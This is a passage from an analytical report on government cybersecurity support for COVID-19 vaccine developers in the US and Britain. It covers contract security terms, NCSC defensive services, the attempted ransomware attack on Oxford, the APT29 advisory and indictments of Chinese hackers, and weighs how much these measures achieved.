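Standard clauses also restricted the use of certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, and of products from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Moderna had to send any paper about the work to the government for a security review before submitting it for publication.

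The timetable was slow for such an urgent programme. After receiving the main security plan, the government had ten business days to comment, and Moderna then had 30 days to submit a final version. If both sides used all their time, they would finish in early November. Even then, Moderna only had to provide a timeline for putting the required measures in place. Its large final-stage trial had begun on 27 July, before the contract started, and regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The plan may therefore have done more to protect manufacturing and delivery than research, unless Moderna already had most of the measures in place.

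The most detailed requirements were in a six-page attachment that the government left out of the published contract. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Moderna had to use Cyber Hygiene or how quickly it had to report a break-in. The contract's list of standard clauses does not include the Pentagon's usual one giving contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident. Moderna did have to report any problem likely to significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. That would surely include a serious ransomware attack, but it might not include a theft of research that didn't disrupt the work.

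Moderna would also earn an extra $3 per dose, or $300 million in total, if regulators authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021. They did so just over six weeks before the deadline. HHS initially blacked out this bonus and many other terms, according to WNYC's *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms*, but a copy that includes the bonus is now public. The bonus gave Moderna a financial reason to guard against attacks that could stop or delay its work, but not against spies who copied files without slowing it down.

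The government was also prepared to pay for better security. Moderna had a separate development contract with the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds work on vaccines for emergencies. Under an amended version from July, BARDA's *Development of an mRNA Vaccine for SARS-CoV-2* (2020), all COVID-19 contracts had to address security. If Moderna did not sign another government contract with security terms within 45 days, it had to estimate the cost of adding such terms to this one. BARDA would then increase the contract's value to cover any extra requirements the government imposed.

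The Army contract took effect about two weeks later, so it probably met this condition. It set a fixed price per dose, and Moderna presumably had to pay for its original security plan out of that price.

At least one supplier had terms similar to Moderna's, though BARDA's rule does not mean that every company had the same duties. The Department of Defense (2020) used "standard language" on security in its contract with Controlant, an Icelandic company that monitored vaccine temperatures. The language applied to all employees who worked on critical information related to Operation Warp Speed. Controlant also had to report where it and its subcontractors did the work and, during a declared health emergency, update the government within two business days of an important change.

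Companies further down the supply chain were harder to reach through contracts because many sold only to other companies. Moderna had to pass the Army contract's confidentiality rules on to all its subcontractors, but the published security clauses include no similar requirement. Moderna did have to give the government a list of its critical components and key equipment suppliers, with addresses and contacts. Such a list could have helped Corman's group search for small suppliers.

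## How did Britain and other allies protect their researchers?

In Britain one agency, the NCSC, did most of the work that several agencies shared in the United States. It helped the University of Oxford, drug companies and the suppliers that would make and deliver the doses. It also had to protect the National Health Service (NHS), and it has published much more about protecting hospitals than about protecting vaccine laboratories.

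### Help for the NHS, AstraZeneca and Oxford

By the summer of 2020, the NCSC was supporting universities, drug companies and the Vaccine Taskforce, the government body that decided how vaccines would be funded, bought, manufactured and distributed.

The NCSC had unusually broad access to the NHS because the health department had signed a "Direction" consenting to security checks of NHS computer systems. The agency scanned more than a million NHS internet addresses, told hospitals about more than 160 serious weaknesses and searched 1.4 million devices for signs of intruders. The health department could not sign on behalf of AstraZeneca or Oxford, so each presumably decided for itself how much to let the NCSC see.

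Little is publicly known about what government help AstraZeneca received. In its November 2020 statement on the reported hacking attempts, the NCSC said it was giving "ongoing and proactive support" to vaccine research in Britain. It did not say which services AstraZeneca received, and added that it does not routinely give updates on operational matters. A drugmaker of that size presumably had a capable security team and may not have needed much help.

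The University of Oxford was harder to defend. It has many departments, colleges and research centres that value their independence, and they run several networks with very different equipment. Graham Ingram, then the university's chief information security officer, said this made a "unified approach to information security" difficult. He was speaking in the New Statesman's *Covid-19 and cyber security* (2021), a round table that the security company Sophos sponsored.

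Oxford put emergency protections on the systems that supported its vaccine research. One was multi-factor authentication, a second login check that CISA had recommended in May to counter password spraying. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, Oxford extended it to the whole university, covering nearly 70,000 accounts.

*Keeping Oxford secure* (Ingram, 2023) reports that Oxford confirmed 2,091 cyber incidents between 1 January and 12 September 2020 and 199 in the same period of 2023, a fall of about 90 percent. Ingram attributed part of the fall to the introduction of multi-factor authentication. But Oxford had also bought a better email filter, and by 2023 it was no longer running one of the most closely watched research projects in the world, so it is hard to tell how much multi-factor authentication contributed.

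### Protective DNS and Early Warning

The NCSC's Protective DNS service stops computers from connecting to websites and servers that hackers are known to use. DNS stands for Domain Name System, the internet's address book. When someone clicks a link, their computer looks up the site's name in this system to get a numerical address, then connects to that address. Malicious software often uses the same kind of lookup to contact the hackers who control it.

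The service works in four steps:

1. An organisation sets up its network to send these lookups to Protective DNS, which the company Nominet runs for the NCSC.
2. The service compares each name with a list of names linked to malicious activity.
3. If the name is not on the list, the service returns the address and the user notices nothing.
4. If the name is on the list, the service withholds the address, so the computer cannot connect. It also keeps a record of the attempt.

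According to *Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's report on 2020, the service handled more than 237 billion lookups that year and blocked nearly 105 million, or about one in 2,300. More than 10 million of the blocked lookups were for names linked to ransomware. Blocking can help even after an attacker has got in. For example, a malicious program called Emotet often arrived by email and then fetched ransomware from elsewhere. If Emotet could not reach its controllers, the ransomware might never arrive.

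Unlike CISA's Cyber Hygiene scans, Protective DNS could stop some attacks without the victim having to act. But it only blocks domain names already identified as malicious, so a hacker with a new domain may get through. It also misses devices that send their lookups elsewhere. The number of lookups dipped in March 2020, and the NCSC suspected that the service no longer covered many people working from home. The NCSC later launched an app that sent their laptops' lookups through Protective DNS again.

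The list is more useful if the NCSC can add to it quickly. Officials used to need several hours to work out which technical details of a threat, called indicators of compromise (IoCs), they could share outside the intelligence world. The NCSC then built a tool, the IoC Machine, that did this in seconds. Between March and August 2020, the NCSC shared more than 200,000 indicators with Protective DNS and its other partners at home and abroad.

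Before the pandemic, only public bodies could use Protective DNS. In March 2020 the NCSC began adding NHS hospital trusts as fast as it could, starting with those that ran the emergency Nightingale hospitals. In October CISA warned that hackers were targeting American healthcare, and the NCSC responded by connecting Britain's Health and Social Care Network, which has more than 1,000 organisations, to the service within 24 hours.

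At about the same time, the NCSC offered Protective DNS to the vaccine supply chain and to the Lighthouse Labs, which processed COVID-19 tests. It had never offered the service to private companies before, and it did not say how many accepted. Oxford's vaccine was in late-stage trials by October, so the offer came too late to protect the early research but in time for most of the manufacturing and delivery.

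Early Warning, the NCSC's other main service of this kind, sends alerts but does not block anything. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks them against its threat information. According to *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*, a notice on a Northern Irish business advice site, a daily alert covers possible break-ins and signs that hackers are misusing the organisation's computers, for instance as part of a botnet, a group of hijacked machines. A weekly alert lists vulnerable software and open ports, through which outsiders can connect.

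The service therefore combines some of what CISA did through Overwatch and Cyber Hygiene. But Overwatch was temporary and served organisations connected with Operation Warp Speed, whereas Early Warning is free to any British organisation with a fixed internet address or a domain name. The NCSC launched it in May 2021, four months after Britain began giving people the Oxford vaccine. UKAuthority's *NCSC launches cyber early warning service* says the launch followed a successful pilot with users from several sectors. Vaccine researchers could have received the alerts during the clinical trials only if they took part in that pilot, and it is unclear whether any did.

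### The ransomware attack on Oxford

In November 2021 the NCSC revealed that someone had tried to attack Oxford with ransomware during the vaccine work. The attack failed, but it could have caused significant disruption. The incident appeared in the NCSC's review of the year to August 2021, so it probably happened after the summer of 2020.

Journalists who covered the review gave different accounts. ITPro's *NCSC* (2021) says the vaccine team "called in" security experts after hackers had targeted it. Cherwell's *Hackers targeted Oxford vaccine research* (2021), from a student newspaper at the university, says experts alerted the researchers to the threat and the NCSC then helped them. It is therefore unclear whether the NCSC came to the rescue after the team was targeted or helped it respond to a timely warning.

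The NCSC's press release differs slightly from both news stories. The NCSC said Oxford had "protected itself" from the attempt "as a result of implementing the NCSC's services", which means the defences were already in place when the attack came. The press release is also the most direct evidence, since both news stories were second-hand accounts of the NCSC's review.

Other evidence fits with this. The NCSC had spoken of "ongoing" support for vaccine research in November 2020, and an Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell that the agency had helped to protect the research "throughout the pandemic". Oxford therefore already knew the NCSC when the attack began, though the university may well have phoned the agency at that point.

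Ingram's recollections suggest that the NCSC and the university should share the credit. He wrote that the emergency measures around the vaccine systems intercepted some attacks in 2020, while the university's existing tools, such as Sophos software, caught others. He did not say which of these, if any, stopped the ransomware. The University of Oxford's *How the Information Security Office and the National Cyber Security Centre keeps...* reports that he spoke at an event for the NCSC at the Oxford Vaccine Group in 2024, where he praised a joint effort by his own team, the medical sciences division, departmental IT staff, the NCSC and Jisc, which runs the British universities' shared network.

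Defences that Oxford had already installed, some of them from the NCSC, most likely stopped the ransomware, and the agency's staff probably also helped the university deal with the incident. There is no good evidence that a specific tip-off was decisive. The NCSC did not name the services that worked, so it is unclear whether Protective DNS was one of them.

It is hard to judge how close the attack came to succeeding. Patrick Grant, one of the university's pro-vice-chancellors, said at the same event that "we came close to seeing our research being critically disrupted". Ingram said that Oxford and the NCSC had avoided a "calamity" that could have affected millions of lives. Neither mentioned the ransomware, so they may have meant the whole series of attacks. They were also thanking guests for their help, so they had little reason to play down the danger.

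Hackers did get into another part of the university, the Division of Structural Biology, which did research related to COVID-19. In February 2021 the NCSC was investigating the break-in, after access details for some of the division's systems turned up online, according to ITPro's *Oxford University COVID lab falls victim to hackers*. The incident was separate from the ransomware attack. It fits Ingram's description of a university with many networks, where the strongest protection covered only certain systems.

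### Britain's incident figures

The NCSC's annual totals count only the incidents that the agency handled, across every sector, so they don't measure how many attacks targeted vaccine research.

| Year to the end of August | Incidents handled | Related to the pandemic or health | What the NCSC counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 723 | About 200 (28%) | Incidents related to coronavirus |
| 2021 | 777 | About 20% (roughly 155) | Incidents at organisations linked to health, including vaccine bodies |

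The total rose by about 7 percent. The NCSC attributed this partly to its own work to find threats, so the rise does not necessarily mean that hackers were more active.

The fall from 28 to 20 percent is even less informative, because the two categories are different. The 2020 category covers attacks related to the pandemic, including those on companies outside the health sector. The 2021 category covers attacks on the health sector as a whole, including those unrelated to the pandemic, and on important organisations in the vaccine rollout. Attacks on vaccine researchers were therefore only some of the 155 or so incidents in 2021, and the NCSC did not publish a separate number for them.

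### MI5 and Canada

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also worked to protect vaccine research. Its new director general, Ken McCallum, discussed this work at his first press briefing, in October 2020, and called the first usable vaccine a large "global prize" that would interest other countries, according to The Business Standard's *Britain's spies defending Covid-19 vaccine work, says MI5 chief*.

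McCallum said his officers were working to "protect the integrity of UK research". He was worried about theft and about people using disinformation to "sow doubt", as the Inverness Courier's *What are MI5's priorities?* reported. But he did not name any laboratory that MI5 had helped or describe what its officers did. The public evidence for MI5's role is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the NCSC's role, which Oxford has confirmed.

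MI5 had some earlier contact with universities. In September 2019 the NCSC and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a security advice body that answered to MI5's director general, launched a campaign called Trusted Research to warn academics about hostile states. At least some British researchers had therefore already received advice on espionage when the pandemic began.

Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, backed the NCSC's July 2020 advisory on APT29. The two agencies agreed on who the attackers were, but the advisory doesn't show how much direct help Canadian agencies gave their own researchers, or what Australia's agencies did for theirs.

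### One agency or several

The British and American governments both linked security to the body that bought their vaccines, although they organised it differently. The American Security and Assurance team was part of Operation Warp Speed, whereas Britain's NCSC supported the Vaccine Taskforce from outside.

Britain also had fewer developers to protect. Besides Oxford's vaccine, the main British candidate was Imperial College London's, which was still in early trials in October 2020. The U.S. program Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines. One agency could more easily manage the British workload, so its success would not prove that the same design could have worked in the United States.

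The NCSC's main advantage was that it belonged to an intelligence agency, GCHQ, so the people who advised Oxford worked for the same organisation as those who collected signals intelligence. CISA had to rely on separate agencies for the intelligence behind Overwatch. The British arrangement probably made it easier to pass on warnings, but secrecy was still a problem. Before the IoC Machine, NCSC officials took hours to work out what they could tell anyone else.

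Corman's comparison with the fire department would have been harder for the NCSC to make. It is not a regulator or a police force either, but it is part of a spy agency, and a company might hesitate to let it look around its network. Oxford does not seem to have minded. The university has publicly thanked the NCSC several times and invited its staff back to the Oxford Vaccine Group in 2024.

The British government also started looking for important suppliers earlier than CISA, which began its search for small vaccine suppliers only in the summer. At the beginning of the outbreak, the NCSC and other departments began listing "essential service providers" and adapted an existing database of national infrastructure to see how these organisations depended on each other. The NCSC contacted 1,283 of the providers, which passed its advice on to hundreds of their own suppliers.

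The British list covered the whole pandemic response, including online supermarkets, hauliers and ventilator makers, whereas Corman looked specifically for companies whose failure could stop a vaccine. The British approach reached many organisations quickly, but it may have missed a tiny company like the American mRNA supplier.

CISA was more open about its vaccine work than the NCSC. CISA's Brandon Wales told the Senate what share of the most important organisations used each service, but the NCSC's account in its 2020 review gives no such figures. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how much of each country's vaccine effort used the protection on offer.

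### Universities after the pandemic

The agencies kept working with universities after the emergency. In April 2024 McCallum, NCSC interim chief executive Felicity Oswald and deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden briefed the heads of the 24 leading research universities in the Russell Group. They warned that foreign states were targeting sensitive research, according to The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage*.

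The briefing followed a new review of threats to universities, but in a statement for the Oxford event, Oswald described it as part of the same "collective approach" that had protected the vaccine.

The government was considering security vetting for key researchers in a few fields, particularly those with both civilian and military uses. Clearances could also let senior university staff receive intelligence briefings, which would address one obstacle American companies faced in 2020. The Russell Group supported clearances for key staff and asked for more money for security.

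Neil Ashdown, a doctoral researcher who studies how intelligence agencies work with private organisations, warned that strict controls could damage the research they were meant to protect, because scientists at the frontier need to collaborate and move quickly. He also told The Record that it can be hard to know which projects matter to national security, and gave AI research as a prime example. Officials in 2020 had an easier choice, because a COVID-19 vaccine was clearly worth protecting.

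## What did public warnings and criminal charges add?

CISA's private warnings went only to organisations it already knew about. Public documents could also reach those it didn't know about, such as a university laboratory or a small supplier, but the hackers could read them too. Between 5 May and 21 July 2020, the US government and its allies published two general warnings, a technical advisory on a Russian group and criminal charges against two Chinese men.

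### Two warnings in May

On 5 May CISA and the NCSC explained how state-backed groups were using password spraying, which means trying one common password on every account before moving on to a second. This avoids the lockout that many systems impose after several wrong passwords in a row. If a company has 5,000 accounts and locks any of them after five wrong guesses, an attacker can try "Spring2020" once on every account without locking anyone out. If one employee in a thousand uses that password, the attacker gets into five accounts.

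According to the NCSC, attackers gathered employees' names from public sources and often guessed passwords based on the month, the season or the company's name. In earlier cases they had used a hacked email account to download the organisation's address list, then tried common passwords on every account in it. The agencies had also seen groups scanning companies' websites for unpatched flaws, including a known one in Citrix products and others in VPNs from three other suppliers.

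A defender could act on this advice the same day by banning common passwords, turning on a second login check and installing updates. CISA (2020) suggested passwords made of three random words. A laboratory could also search its login records for signs of password spraying, a few failed attempts on each of many accounts. But the agencies did not name a country or publish the addresses of the hackers' servers, which made it harder for a laboratory to check whether these groups had already got in.

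Eight days later, the FBI and CISA did name a country, China, in a notice about a page long. The FBI was investigating the "targeting and compromise" of American research organisations, which means some break-ins had succeeded. The notice contained no technical indicators, and much of its advice was standard, such as installing updates quickly.

Two points in the FBI and CISA warning were more specific to vaccine research. The agencies warned about "non-traditional collectors", officials' term for people such as students or visiting researchers who gather information without being professional spies. They also told laboratories to guard against insiders and suspend the access of users who behaved unusually. The advice was reasonable, but an employer that knew little more than which country was behind the threat might suspect staff because of their nationality.

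The agencies also told organisations to expect more attacks once the press had reported their links to COVID-19 research. A company that had this warning could strengthen its defences before announcing trial results. The warning also suggests that naming the victims of an attack might attract other hackers, which is one reason for governments to avoid doing so.

### The advisory on APT29

The advisory of 16 July gave defenders much more usable information. According to a summary on UCLA's IT security site, APT29 scanned its targets' internet addresses for software with known flaws, then exploited those flaws using publicly available methods. The group also sent emails designed to steal login details. The updates and login checks that the agencies had recommended in May would therefore have stopped some of its attacks.

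The agencies published indicators to help organizations detect hackers who had already got in. The advisory and three accompanying reports from CISA covered three malicious programs called WellMess, WellMail and SoreFang. WellMail runs commands on an infected computer and sends the results to a server whose address the hackers wrote into the program. The CISA reports included 36 samples, according to FortiGuard Labs' *CISA and NCSC Advisory for APT 29*.

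A company's security staff could check their network records and files against the listed server addresses and digital fingerprints, as they could with the indicators CISA shared privately. They could also look for the hackers' certificates, the files that WellMess and WellMail used to set up encrypted connections.

The certificates were especially useful because defenders could use them to find servers that were not on the list. The hackers had used the same made-up identification number, 0102030406, in certificates for both programs. In a passage quoted by BleepingComputer, the NCSC explained that defenders could search for that number to find more samples and servers.

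Some indicators are also harder for hackers to replace than others. Hackers can give a file a new fingerprint by making a tiny change to it. IETF's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide from an internet standards body, explains that replacing a server can take more work. The hackers may have to find a new hosting provider and rewrite any program that contains the old address.

Private researchers first reported WellMess in 2018, but nobody had publicly linked it to APT29. The new information encouraged others to examine it again. In August, PwC (2020) published an analysis of another program, which probably ran on an intermediate server and passed data from infected computers to a second server.

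But using the indicators required someone who knew how to search network records, and many of the small suppliers that worried Corman had no one who could do that.

### The charges against two Chinese hackers

Five days later, US prosecutors announced an 11-count indictment against Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The charges were believed to be the first in the US against foreign hackers for targeting coronavirus research, according to Axios' *U.S. charges Chinese hackers for targeting COVID-19 research* (2020).

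COVID-19 was a small part of the case. Prosecutors alleged that the men had hacked hundreds of organisations over more than ten years, and investigators first discovered the hacking on computers at Hanford, an Energy Department site in Washington State. The indictment did not accuse them of obtaining any coronavirus research from the companies they had probed (Associated Press, *U.S. accuses Chinese hackers in targeting of covid-19 research*, 2020).

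The charges still gave defenders some useful information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the men mainly exploited publicly known software flaws, some so new that many users would not yet have installed the fixes. They packed stolen files into encrypted archives, changed the file extensions to make the archives look like pictures, and hid material in the victim's recycle bin. Security staff could search for unusually large files labeled as pictures in odd places.

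The men also allegedly returned to organisations they had stolen from before, sometimes years later, so past victims had good reason to check their systems again. In several cases the FBI and the victims' staff had stopped the men from stealing more. These details were less practical than the July advisory on APT29 because prosecutors were setting out a criminal case, while the advisory was written for people who run networks.

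### The case for and against naming the attacker

A government can publish indicators without saying who is behind the attack. Governments that name another state usually want to deter similar attacks, raise awareness and show that they consider the activity unacceptable, according to *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.

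The argument about awareness is plausible. A security manager who wants money for new equipment will probably find it easier to persuade the board if three governments have just accused Russian spies of targeting the industry. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's cybersecurity director, cited the group's long record of spying when she urged "everyone to take this threat seriously". But there seems to be no public evidence of how many companies spent more or changed their defences because of the accusation.

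Supporters also argue that exposure makes spying harder. Hackers depend on secrecy, so publishing their methods forces them to adapt or reconsider their plans, according to an article in War on the Rocks. But hackers can also learn from the publication what defenders have noticed. A group that learns it was identified through its certificates can replace them, perhaps before slower victims have searched for the old ones.

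The accused governments can also deny involvement. Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, said Russia had "nothing at all to do with these attempts", according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Says Russian Hackers Are Trying To Steal Coronavirus Vaccine Research*. IPWatchdog reported that the NCSC was at least 95 percent confident that APT29 belonged to Russian intelligence, but outsiders could not check the secret intelligence that may have supported this judgement. The indicators were still useful despite the denial, because blocking a malicious server works equally well whoever runs it.

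CFR's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* warns that frequent accusations can also give a country's own public a skewed picture of cyber conflict. Governments have little reason to publicise their own hacking, so people may hear only about hacking by rival countries.

### Did the advisory set the Russians back?

The NSA claimed that the APT29 advisory set the Russians back. This could mean that the hackers lost access to some victims, had to spend time on new tools, or stopped targeting vaccine research. The evidence is strongest for the second possibility.

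In May 2021 the British and American agencies wrote in NCSC's *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021) that the hackers appeared to have reacted to the July 2020 advisory by changing their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to avoid detection. In particular, the hackers had started using Sliver, a free program that security testers use to control computers they have broken into. The SVR is Russia's foreign intelligence service, which the agencies by then identified with APT29.

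This partly supports the NSA's claim, but the hackers did not have to build Sliver themselves. The NCSC thought they had probably adopted it to keep access to "a number of the existing WellMess and WellMail victims". So the hackers were still in some networks despite the advisory, and some victims may have thought they were safe after finding only the old malware.

The new tool also made the defenders' job harder in some ways. Legitimate testers use Sliver, so finding it does not prove that Russian spies are present. The hackers often used a separate server for each victim, so an address found at one company might not help another. The agencies did not publish rules for detecting Sliver until May 2021, almost ten months after the first advisory.

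In June 2021 the security company Recorded Future found that two WellMess servers listed in the July 2020 advisory were also still running. Someone had updated them in November 2020 but left the telltale certificates in place. On 8 May 2021, computers at ten organisations, including an Australian healthcare district, were in contact with one of these servers, according to Recorded Future's *Additional Entities Targeted by DarkSide Affiliate, TAG-21*.

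It is unclear who controlled the servers by then. Several of the organisations had also been in contact with a server used by a ransomware gang, and the wide range of targets did not look like normal Russian espionage. Recorded Future thought it most likely that the spies and the gang had separately attacked the same organisations, but criminals might have gained access to the old servers. Either way, these organisations were apparently not blocking an address that governments had published almost ten months earlier.

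The following month another company, RiskIQ, found about three dozen WellMess servers that it believed APT29 was still using, CyberScoop's *Evidence suggests Russia’s SVR is still using ‘WellMess’ malware, despite US warnings* reported. RiskIQ did not know what the servers were for or who the targets were. According to SecurityWeek, the company had also found no malware communicating with them, so the finding is weaker evidence than the agencies' own account of the switch to Sliver.

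APT29 may have stopped pursuing vaccine research, since the agencies' 2021 advisory described that targeting as "time-bound" and placed it in 2020. But the public accusation may not have been the reason. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, less than four weeks after the accusation, and its spies may then have had less need for foreign research. Officials also suggested in July that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, so the hackers may have had little access to lose.

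APT29 did not give up spying. The group was also behind the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, in which hackers tampered with a company's software updates to get into many of its customers' networks. The July advisory most likely helped some organisations find intruders and forced APT29 to change tools at others. That was a modest setback, and there is no public count of the organisations that used the advisory's indicators to remove the group.

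Later research also casts doubt on how much publication hinders attackers in general. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) searched a large set of network traffic records for indicators of compromise from two leading commercial providers. They could see malicious activity up to 150 days before and after publication. Most of the indicators pointed to resources attackers had already abandoned. For one provider, activity peaked about 30 days before publication.

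The WellMess servers do not fit this pattern, since at least two were still running long after the advisory. The study also used commercial indicators and traffic records, which would not show how long hackers spent rewriting their malware. Even so, Bouwman and colleagues give good reason to doubt that publishing a list of servers usually does attackers much harm.

### Did accusations and charges deter anyone?

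Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that hackers decided not to make. But the groups and agencies accused in 2020 kept working. *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (Jakusz, 2025) studied indicators, including 91 domain names, from campaigns that APT29 ran in Europe in 2023 and 2024.

James Lewis, a prominent cyber policy writer, blamed the lack of consequences. "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything," he said, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024). *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), which uses the public response to a 2022 Iranian cyberattack on Albania as a case study, is more hopeful. It argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish that states object to a kind of behaviour. This may be true over decades, but it would not have helped a vaccine developer in 2020.

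Unlike a diplomatic statement, criminal charges expose individual hackers to punishment. Announcing the case against Li and Dong, FBI Deputy Director David Bowdich said it showed the "serious consequences" that Chinese intelligence and its helpers would face. But both men lived in China, which does not extradite its own citizens, and they do not appear to have faced trial.

A later case suggests that the charges did little to deter others. US prosecutors accuse another Chinese man, Xu Zewei, of stealing COVID-19 research for the Shanghai branch of the same intelligence ministry. In February 2020, more than two months before the first of the four documents appeared, he allegedly broke into a research university in Texas and copied the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists. From late 2020, after the charges against Li and Dong, he allegedly helped exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software.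 That campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*.

Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) called it a rare instance of a Chinese hacker appearing in an American court. Xu has pleaded not guilty and says the police detained the wrong man (Cluley, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*, 2026). His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

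Prosecutors had kept the indictment against Xu secret until the month of his arrest, so he may not have known that a trip to Italy was risky. Li and Dong could read about their charges in the news and stay at home. Announcing charges early can warn potential victims, but it also makes an arrest less likely.

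## Did the protection work?

As far as anyone outside government can tell, no cyberattack delayed the COVID-19 vaccines and no hacker changed the trial data. Hackers did get into some organisations working on vaccines and treatments, and they probably stole research. It is very hard to tell how much harm the agencies prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without their help.

### No known delay

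In July 2021 The Verge reported that cyberattacks had not so far delayed the development or distribution of the vaccines. It had interviewed members of CISA's COVID task force, who would probably have heard about a serious stoppage at a major company. Steve Luczynski, who led the task force, said it was hard to tell definitively whether its work had prevented delays, but he was "confident we contributed to making things better".

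The dates fit this account. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine in time for the programme's January 2021 target, so an attack that delayed the company by several months would have been hard to hide. A three-day delay at a small supplier would have been easy to miss, especially when factories were already waiting weeks for materials because of ordinary shortages. The Verge reported that neither the SolarWinds hack nor the fraudulent emails to the cold chain had "major impacts" on the vaccines, which does not rule out small setbacks.

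There were some near misses, including the failed ransomware attack on Oxford. Beau Woods said that a few organisations spotted something suspicious, thought they had dealt with it in time, and asked CISA to double-check. This suggests that they trusted CISA and found it useful, though they had already acted before contacting it.

There may also have been few hackers trying to delay the vaccines. Bryan Ware of CISA said in September 2020 that the activity his agency was seeing was espionage. Spies usually want to go unnoticed, and stopping a production line would attract attention. That same month, FBI Director Christopher Wray told a House committee about "efforts to disrupt our national response to the pandemic", according to The Washington Times (2020). But the national response also included hospitals and testing, so his statement does not contradict Ware's.

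Spies could still have caused a delay by accident. Krebs told the House committee that reckless hackers could have disrupted the work at vaccine laboratories, for example by crashing a server that scientists needed. The lack of delay therefore depended partly on how careful the spies were. Ransomware gangs disrupt their victims on purpose, so if the agencies' help did prevent a delay, it was most likely by stopping criminals.

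### No known tampering

There is no public sign that anyone altered the data from a vaccine trial. This is weaker evidence than we have on delay, because 20 altered records could go unnoticed more easily than a factory shutdown. To find them, someone has to compare the company's database with the original records at the trial sites. Trial monitors routinely do some of this, mainly to catch mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell whether those checks would have caught a skilled hacker's changes.

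The armed escorts protected the files only on their way to the FDA. They could not help if an intruder had already changed the records on the company's own computers.

If hackers had made a poor vaccine look excellent, the deception would probably have come out once millions of people had taken it, because doctors would have seen many of them fall ill. It would have been harder to discover that hackers had made a good vaccine look mediocre, because regulators might have rejected it, and then nobody would have learned how well it worked.

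The attackers' aims may explain the lack of tampering better than the defences do. Spies trying to help their country copy a vaccine need accurate data, so they gain nothing by corrupting it. Hackers did alter some vaccine-related emails before leaking them, but they had stolen those emails from the EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, rather than from the developers' networks.

### Theft of research

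The protection did not keep every hacker out. The FBI's Tonya Ugoretz confirmed "some intrusions" at research institutions in spring 2020, according to Michigan Public. Krebs later mentioned intrusions at vaccine laboratories when describing Chinese and Russian espionage.

Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020), published on 13 November, is the best evidence that hackers were still getting in that autumn. Microsoft had detected one Russian group and two North Korean groups targeting seven companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most were vaccine makers with products already in clinical trials. The Russian group was guessing passwords, one North Korean group posed as recruiters, and the other pretended to represent the World Health Organization.

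Microsoft said that its products blocked most of these attacks and that it had offered help where attacks succeeded. Pressman (2020) pointed out in *Hackers are trying to disrupt and steal COVID-19 vaccine research* that Microsoft gave no further details about the successful attacks. It is therefore unclear whether any of them hit an American company, or whether the hackers got further than one employee's email account.

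It is also harder to credit the government because Microsoft attributed the blocking to protections built into its own products. Microsoft had a commercial reason to praise them, but it could also see attempts to log in to its customers' accounts, which CISA generally could not. Another 195 organisations had joined AccountGuard, a Microsoft service that warned health care and human rights groups working on COVID-19 about threats. If a vaccine maker used Microsoft's protections, joined Cyber Hygiene and had its own security team, it would be hard to say which of them kept the hackers out.

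The evidence about individual developers is patchy:

- **Moderna** confirmed that the FBI had told it about suspected "information reconnaissance activities", according to Claims Journal (2020). Reconnaissance means looking for a way in, so this does not show that the hackers succeeded. China rejected the accusation.
- **Pfizer** is a disputed case. In February 2021 a South Korean lawmaker, Ha Tae-keung, said after an intelligence briefing that North Korea had hacked the company. But South Korea's spy agency said its report had not mentioned Pfizer, according to DW's *South Korea* (2021). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Pfizer vaccine data* (2021) lists it as unclear whether the alleged operation succeeded.
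- **Novavax and AstraZeneca** had faced attempted break-ins by suspected North Korean hackers the year before, according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine data*.

None of this confirms that hackers stole research from any of the six developers that Operation Warp Speed backed. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never discover the theft, and it has little reason to announce one if it does.

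The most specific allegation of theft is that Xu Zewei took researchers' mailboxes from a university in Texas, which he denies. The Justice Department says he reported getting into the network in February 2020, and about three days later a Chinese intelligence officer told him which mailboxes to target. If the allegation is true, some COVID-19 research was stolen before the agencies began protecting vaccine work in March, so the theft does not show that their protection failed.

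Throughout 2020, hackers could reach a target before the government could protect it. Wray said in July that after a company or research institution announced promising pandemic research, the FBI sometimes saw Chinese cyber activity against it "almost the next day" (Hudson Institute's *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party*). CISA could not identify a company, win its trust and scan its systems overnight. A little-known laboratory with a sudden success was therefore likely to face its first serious attack without CISA's help.

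### Why the adoption figures don't settle the matter

The share of the most important organisations that had joined Cyber Hygiene rose from 5 to 62 percent, but a company could join the service and ignore every report. A scan could prevent a delay only if it found a flaw that hackers would otherwise have used, the company fixed the flaw before they got to it, and the attack would have held up the vaccine.

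Like Britain's incident totals, counts of warnings and investigations are ambiguous, because a rise may only mean that the agency has become better at finding attacks.

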